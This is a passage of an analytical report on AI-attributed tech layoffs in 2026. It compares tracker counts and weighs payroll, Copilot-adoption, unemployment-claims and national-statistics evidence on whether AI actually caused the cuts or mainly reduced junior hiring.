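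In July, TradingPlatforms linked 90,065 of 160,377 layoffs (56%) to AI. Without Amazon, the share would be 45%, too low to support the "more than half" in the headline.

In its July numbers, TradingPlatforms assigned 51,076 AI-related layoffs to the United States, but its entries for four American companies, Oracle, Amazon, Cognizant and Meta, add up to 68,248. It may have assigned some of these companies' layoffs to other countries, or added Amazon to its company list without updating the country total.

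In August TradingPlatforms raised its count to 163,427 layoffs, 91,215 of them with AI as a factor. Savisheva's comments on AI's role also varied. In July she said that many of the year's layoffs came from strategic decisions rather than AI replacing workers. In ITEdgeNews' *Enterprise tech layoffs hit 13,000 in 2026 as ServiceNow cuts deep* (2026), she said companies had blamed AI for the cuts at Cisco, Monday.com and ServiceNow, and that investors now rewarded layoffs that came with an AI story. IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) shortened this to "all these layoffs were blamed on AI", which a reader could take to mean all 163,427.

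### How 2026 compares with 2025

The table shows the latest totals. A dash means that there is no matching AI count for that total.

| Counter | Period in 2026 | All cuts | AI-attributed | AI share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RationalFX | to the end of March | 78,557 | 37,638 | 48% |
| TradingPlatforms | to early August | 163,427 | 91,215 | 56% |
| Layoffs.fyi | to early September | 123,305 | – | – |
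| TrueUp | to 23 October | 196,349 | – | – |
| Challenger, technology | to the end of November | 178,450 | – | – |
| Challenger, all US industries | to the end of November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The gap between the worldwide trackers is smaller than it was for 2025. TradingPlatforms' August total was only about a third higher than the one Layoffs.fyi reached a month later. There may have been almost no gap in late April, when TradingPlatforms had 93,038 layoffs and *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) gave more than 92,000 at roughly 98 companies, probably from Layoffs.fyi. More than half of TradingPlatforms' total then came from Oracle, Amazon and Meta, whose layoffs were so large that any tracker would probably include them.

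Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) reported in early September that Layoffs.fyi's 2026 count had passed its 2025 total. The count had passed the December figure for 2025, 122,549, but was still 896 short of the later figure, 124,201. With four months left in the year, it was almost certain to pass that as well.

TrueUp's total for 2026 may end up below its 2025 total of 246,000. It counted about 135,700 people laid off by mid-May, including almost 50,000 in March, but only about 60,600 more by 23 October. At the rate since mid-May, the total would be around 222,000 at the end of the year. Matching the 2025 total would take nearly 50,000 more layoffs in the last ten weeks, and reaching the roughly 306,000 that TradingPlatforms forecast in June would take more than 100,000.

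Challenger counted 16% more technology job cuts from January through November 2026 than in the same period of 2025, although the sector's cuts in November alone were 44% lower than a year earlier. Cuts across all industries fell by 41% over the eleven months, mainly because government, retail and warehousing employers announced far fewer. Technology therefore made up 26% of all announced cuts, about twice its share a year before.

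The fall in total cuts also raised AI's share of them. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts through November, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all cuts rose much faster, from 4.7% to 21%. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12%.

Challenger's monthly AI numbers vary even more than RationalFX's. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), AI's share of announced cuts rises from 7% in January to 40% in May, when employers cited it for 38,579 jobs. Employers attributed fewer than 1,400 cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November. Technology employers announced 6,949 cuts for any reason in November, so at least two thirds of that month's AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. Procter & Gamble planned to make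 its supply-chain cuts through automation, so a large part of the November number may be jobs that won't be cut until close to 2030.

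## Whether AI caused the cuts: evidence beyond company statements

AI has probably reduced hiring in some occupations, especially of young people. There is much less evidence that it has caused layoffs on the scale that company statements suggest. No study estimates how many of the 69,840 layoffs in RationalFX's AI count would have happened without AI. The closest research compares workers or companies that AI affected more with those it affected less, and most of it covers the wider economy, not just technology companies.

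### What would show that AI caused a cut

AI caused a job loss if the job would still exist without AI. For a company, the effect is the difference between two numbers:

*effect of AI on employment = employment with AI − employment without AI*

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees dismisses 100 of them and gives AI as the reason. If weak sales would have led it to dismiss 80 people anyway, AI reduced employment by 20 jobs. If the company would otherwise have grown to 1,050 employees, AI reduced employment by 150 jobs, because the company dismissed 100 people and didn't hire another 50. A tracker that relies on the company's statement would attribute 100 layoffs to AI in both cases.

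By this definition, AI also causes layoffs made to pay for AI if the company would otherwise have kept those employees.

Nobody can observe the same company both with and without AI, so researchers estimate what would have happened without it by using a comparison group that AI affected less, such as similar companies that bought an AI tool later. A company's stated reason for layoffs involves no such comparison. An executive may sincerely believe that AI made a cut possible without knowing whether the company would have made it anyway.

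### Why executives may overstate or understate AI's role

Blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes is often called "AI washing". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". He also saw "some real displacement" and said he did not know the exact percentage. OpenAI sells AI, so Altman has an interest in playing down the job losses it causes.

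The most obvious reason for companies to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs is to look better to investors. Fortune (2026) reported that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause was something like past over-hiring. Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, told the magazine that blaming AI also lets companies avoid telling investors about trouble with tariffs, lower immigration and uncertain policy.

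In a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money problems, according to The Daily Upside. An online survey by a careers site is weak evidence of how common the practice is, and hiring managers don't usually write the announcements that trackers count.

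Announcing AI layoffs doesn't seem to do much for a company's share price. Researchers writing in Fortune in August 2026 found that the average return after such announcements was close to zero, though Block's shares jumped. Executives may still expect their share price to rise. The researchers also found that some companies had dismissed people to free up money before investing heavily in AI.

Exaggeration also carries a legal risk. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), warned that companies can face "serious repercussions" if financial regulators think they have misled investors.

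Other executives have reasons to understate AI's role in layoffs. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs an HR software company, told Bloomberg that attributing a layoff to AI carries "real reputational risk" (reprinted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). Employees, customers and politicians may object. A company can cite efficiency or new technology instead.

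Some employers seem to have become more willing to name AI as a reason for job cuts during 2025. By July, Challenger, Gray & Christmas had recorded about 20,000 US job cuts attributed to "technological updates" but only 75 attributed to AI, according to IT Brew's *Worries about AI coming for your job might not be overhyped* (2025). By the end of the year, its AI count had reached 54,836. A few large announcements, such as Amazon's in October, explain part of the rise, but the number of jobs lost to AI is very unlikely to have grown more than 700-fold in a few months. The July count was therefore probably too low, and the year-end count may be too high.

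*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, an October 2026 article in the trade publication Human Resources Director, sets Challenger's count against the view of Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast. Magrini rejected the idea that AI was replacing workers "en masse" and said, "Simply put, we are not seeing that in the labor data." The article combines Challenger's published totals with separate comments from each firm and is not a joint analysis. Magrini's remark is an expert opinion and does not rule out replacement on a smaller scale.

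### New York's question about automation

New York State's labour department has asked employers about automation on its WARN form since March 2025, on Governor Kathy Hochul's instructions. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology, according to National Law Review.

No company ticked the automation checkbox on New York's layoff notices in the first year. More than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had filed notices by February 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Amazon's New York notices would cover only a small part of its 14,000 corporate cuts.

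US employers attributed about 4.5% of their announced job cuts to AI in 2025. At that rate, about seven of the New York companies would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough because the 4.5% is a share of jobs, not companies, but it suggests that employers describe layoffs differently to the state than to investors.

National Law Review suggested that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or it was and companies weren't reporting it. The wording of the question may also matter. A bank that lays people off to pay for AI could reasonably answer that automation did not contribute, because it has not automated their work.

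The form also misses many job losses. New York employers with at least 50 full-time employees have to file only if they plan to lay off 250 people, or at least 25 who make up a third of the workforce at one site, according to SHRM, an association for HR professionals. Employers don't have to file for smaller layoffs or when they decide to stop hiring.

### Proposals to make employers report AI layoffs

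New York's question was the first of its kind in the United States. SHRM reported that about a dozen other states had their own WARN rules when Hochul announced it, but none required employers to say whether AI was the reason for layoffs.

In early 2026, New York legislators discussed proposals that would go further by requiring companies to estimate how many jobs they had left unfilled because of AI. Some state incentives would depend on compliance. These estimates would fill the largest gap in layoff counts, but a company would have to guess how many people it would have hired without AI, which is the same problem researchers face.

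US Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI and jobs on 21 May 2026. According to a summary in JobRipper AI's *California Targets AI Job Disruption With New Executive Order* (2026), the order directs state agencies to build public data on AI's effect on employment and to update the state's WARN Act so that it gives earlier signals of layoffs. The summary does not mention any requirement for employers to disclose whether AI caused a layoff.

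A reporting law would produce more complete data than press releases do, and every employer would get the same question. But New York's experience suggests that employers would still have incentives to give misleading answers.

### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed data from the US payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, which measures how far a language model could do or speed up the tasks in a job, and compared employment by age. Software development and customer service have high exposure.

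From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. If young people in exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, their employment would have reached 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%:

*shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 19%*

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of the jobs in the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so the 19% shortfall amounts to at most about 1.2% of all the jobs.

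The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. The rate at which young workers left those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it.

The pattern also persists without technology companies or computer occupations, so the end of technology's pandemic hiring boom can't fully explain it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Critics have proposed several other causes:

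- **Interest rates:** the US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. The authors responded to this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). In their August revision, adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the estimate for the most exposed fifth of jobs almost unchanged, at about 18 percentage points below the least exposed fifth.
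- **Earlier trends:** exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then began to decline before ChatGPT. From the peak in 2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 30 points relative to the least exposed. Some 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 took it below its level of 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal would not explain.
- **Education:** exposed jobs employ more graduates, whose studies the pandemic disrupted. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9.
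- **Remote work:** junior staff may be harder to train at a distance. Adjusting for remote work barely changes the result in the ADP data, but other researchers found a much larger effect using online professional profiles and job advertisements.

Education is the hardest of these to settle. If graduates' jobs declined for reasons unrelated to AI, the lower estimate is more accurate. But language models are good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

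The ADP sample may also exaggerate the national pattern. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree much better for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. These sectors include much of the technology industry, so the ADP results are probably more reliable there than for the economy as a whole.

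Two further findings favour AI as a cause. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude mainly to automate tasks. Occupations where people used it mainly for help did not show the same pattern. The decline was also steepest in the states that used Claude most. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain either finding, though both findings rely on usage data from one product.

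### Companies that adopted an AI coding assistant

A study of GitHub Copilot comes closer to measuring what employment would have been without AI. Copilot is an assistant that suggests code and answers programmers' questions. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) followed 5,414 large companies from January 2021 to June 2025. These companies employed 38% of US programmers.

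They first showed why a simple comparison of companies that bought Copilot with those that did not is misleading. Relative to the other companies, the buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10% after late 2022, but their technical workforce grew by about 7%. The first result suggests that AI destroys jobs and the second that it creates them, but neither is reliable because the buyers had hired unusually heavily in 2021, before they could buy Copilot.

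Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. All the companies already paid for GitHub's software for storing and managing code, and their contract review dates were set before Copilot for business launched in January 2023. A large company can more easily buy a new product when its lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting the supplier, so the review date affected when it adopted Copilot. The date should not have affected hiring in any other way.

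A year after their reviews, companies were about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs. They were also hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Since the review led only about a fifth of the companies to adopt, the effect on those companies must have been larger than the average:

*effect of adopting Copilot = effect of the review on hiring / effect of the review on adoption*

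In logarithms, which the paper also uses, this is −0.079 / 0.193 = −0.41, or about 34% fewer hires a month. The paper's quarterly estimate is 29% fewer, with a wide 95% confidence interval that runs from 61% fewer hires to 9% more. The 7.6% difference is more certain because it doesn't depend on the division.

The decline was mainly in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Adopting companies hired roughly 40% fewer junior software engineers, while their hiring of experienced engineers did not change. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews did not reduce the hiring of accountants. Both results make it less likely that an annual budget cut or a general hiring freeze caused the decline.

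Departures of technical staff did not clearly change after a review. The rate was 2.9% higher, which could easily be chance. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that AI coding tools caused mass layoffs of programmers, but the data combine layoffs with resignations, so fewer resignations could have hidden some extra layoffs. The confidence interval also includes increases of up to 12%, and the possible increase at companies that adopted the tools because of the review would be several times higher.

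The companies were also large and well established, averaging about 8,000 employees, so startups may have reacted differently. Dillon's employer, Microsoft, owns GitHub and so has an interest in the result, although the finding on junior hiring is not good publicity for Copilot.

Raymond and Dillon estimate that economic conditions specific to technical occupations explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Even at companies that never bought Copilot, monthly hires fell from 2.7% of the workforce at the start of 2022 to 1.8% at the end of 2024.

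### Layoffs in California's unemployment claims

Unemployment claims give a better view of layoffs, because benefits generally go only to people who lost a job through no fault of their own. Claimants in California select their previous occupation from a list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses those answers to sort claims up to May 2026 by the occupation's exposure to AI.

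The researchers found no general rise in claims from workers exposed to AI. People from highly exposed occupations filed 30.3% of claims from 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8% from 2017 to 2019, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Claims did rise among the groups most similar to technology company employees. People with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed jobs filed about 13,000 claims a month in November 2022, more than 22,000 in July 2023, and still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed higher than in the rest of the state.

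AI probably does not explain most of the 2023 peak, which came only eight months after ChatGPT's release, while technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. That reversal explains claims in 2025 and 2026 less convincingly. Hyman and colleagues think AI's effects may be starting to appear, but do not claim to have separated AI from other causes.

These findings are the main reason not to conclude that AI affects only hiring. They conflict with the payroll study less than they might seem to, because that study found the gap among workers aged 22 to 25, who often can't claim benefits or don't know that they can.

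The researchers also checked whether unemployment claims would reveal layoffs that employers had attributed to AI. They chose six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" cuts between March 2024 and April 2025 and took the layoff dates from WARN notices. Claims from those employers' staff had been steady at about 100 a week and rose sharply in the week of the layoffs. About 58% of the people affected filed a claim within ten weeks. The test shows that claims data can detect a mass layoff, but not that AI caused these six, because the researchers chose them partly from the companies' statements.

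### Why national data can't settle the question

Several economists have looked for AI's effects in national statistics and found little. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations should make up a shrinking share of employment. In an article for Brookings, the researchers wrote that their first report, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, found a mostly stable labour market.

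In January, Oxford Economics also doubted, in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), that companies were replacing workers with AI "on a significant scale". It noted that US employers had attributed 245,000 job cuts to market and economic conditions in the first eleven months of 2025, more than four times as many as they attributed to AI. But this comparison also relies on company statements, whose accuracy is in doubt.

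Their argument about productivity does not have that problem. If companies replaced many workers with software and produced as much as before, output per worker should grow faster. The Irish Times (2026) reported that Oxford Economics saw no such acceleration. It also reported that new US claims for unemployment benefits fell in July 2026 to their lowest weekly level since 1969.

All of this is good evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but it is little help in judging RationalFX's count. About 160 million people have jobs in the United States. Even if all 69,840 AI-attributed layoffs had happened there and AI had caused every one, they would amount to about one worker in 2,300, too few to noticeably change national productivity, unemployment or the job mix.

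### An excuse for layoffs, or an undercount of lost jobs?

People who think AI is mostly an excuse can point to the unchecked automation boxes on New York's layoff notices, the sudden change in how employers explained their cuts in 2025, and the lack of a clear rise in departures at companies that adopted Copilot. According to The Daily Upside, the research firm Forrester put the year's job losses from AI and automation at under 100,000. That estimate doesn't rule out RationalFX's figure of 69,840, though the two cover different groups of employers.

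The opposite argument is that layoffs are the wrong measure, because companies can cut jobs without them. At the average company in the Copilot study, a 29% fall in technical hiring would mean about 39 new technical employees a quarter instead of 55. That is about 64 fewer hires a year, which layoff trackers would not record. Companies can also let teams shrink as people resign, as Salesforce says it did with much of its support staff.

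When one company hires fewer people, the economy does not necessarily lose the same number of jobs. Some of the people the company turned away will have found work at smaller companies or in other occupations, and Raymond and Dillon did not measure how many. But companies that use AI well may also take business from competitors, which could then cut jobs.

The two arguments are compatible. Companies may be blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway while also hiring fewer juniors because of AI. The evidence for the hiring effect is stronger, because the Copilot study has a credible comparison group and the payroll data are consistent with its findings. The evidence on layoffs is too limited to show what share of the AI-attributed cuts AI actually caused.

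### Whether newer data changed the findings

AI models became much more capable in 2026, and the Copilot study's data are the most out of date. They end in June 2025, before Anthropic and Cursor began selling business versions of their coding tools, Claude Code and Cursor, so the study's estimates describe an assistant that mostly suggested code and answered questions.

Job advertisements provide the most recent evidence. In September 2026, postings for the occupations most exposed to AI were 29% below those for the least exposed, down from a 40% gap in July, according to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026). The gap may widen again, and companies don't fill every job they advertise.

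| Evidence | Latest data | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Shortfall for young workers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% |
| Copilot adoption, Raymond and Dillon | June 2025 | No newer data |
| Unemployment claims, Hyman and colleagues | May 2026 | Still no statewide rise; claims from exposed graduates remained high |
| Job advertisements, Revelio Labs | September 2026 | Gap between the most and least exposed jobs narrowed from 40% to 29% in two months |

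Early press reports put the payroll gap at 13%, but that number came from a different calculation. By the current method, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points since then, not six.

As of mid-2026, Yale's researchers still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. They did find that the job mix had changed somewhat faster after AI's arrival than after earlier technologies such as the internet.

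In his firm's report for July 2026, Andy Challenger said employers' hiring was 25% higher than a year earlier (Blumenfeld), and he concluded that AI was changing the labour market but "not dismantling it". Executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% over three years, according to a survey cited by The Irish Times. A reduction that small could come entirely from attrition.
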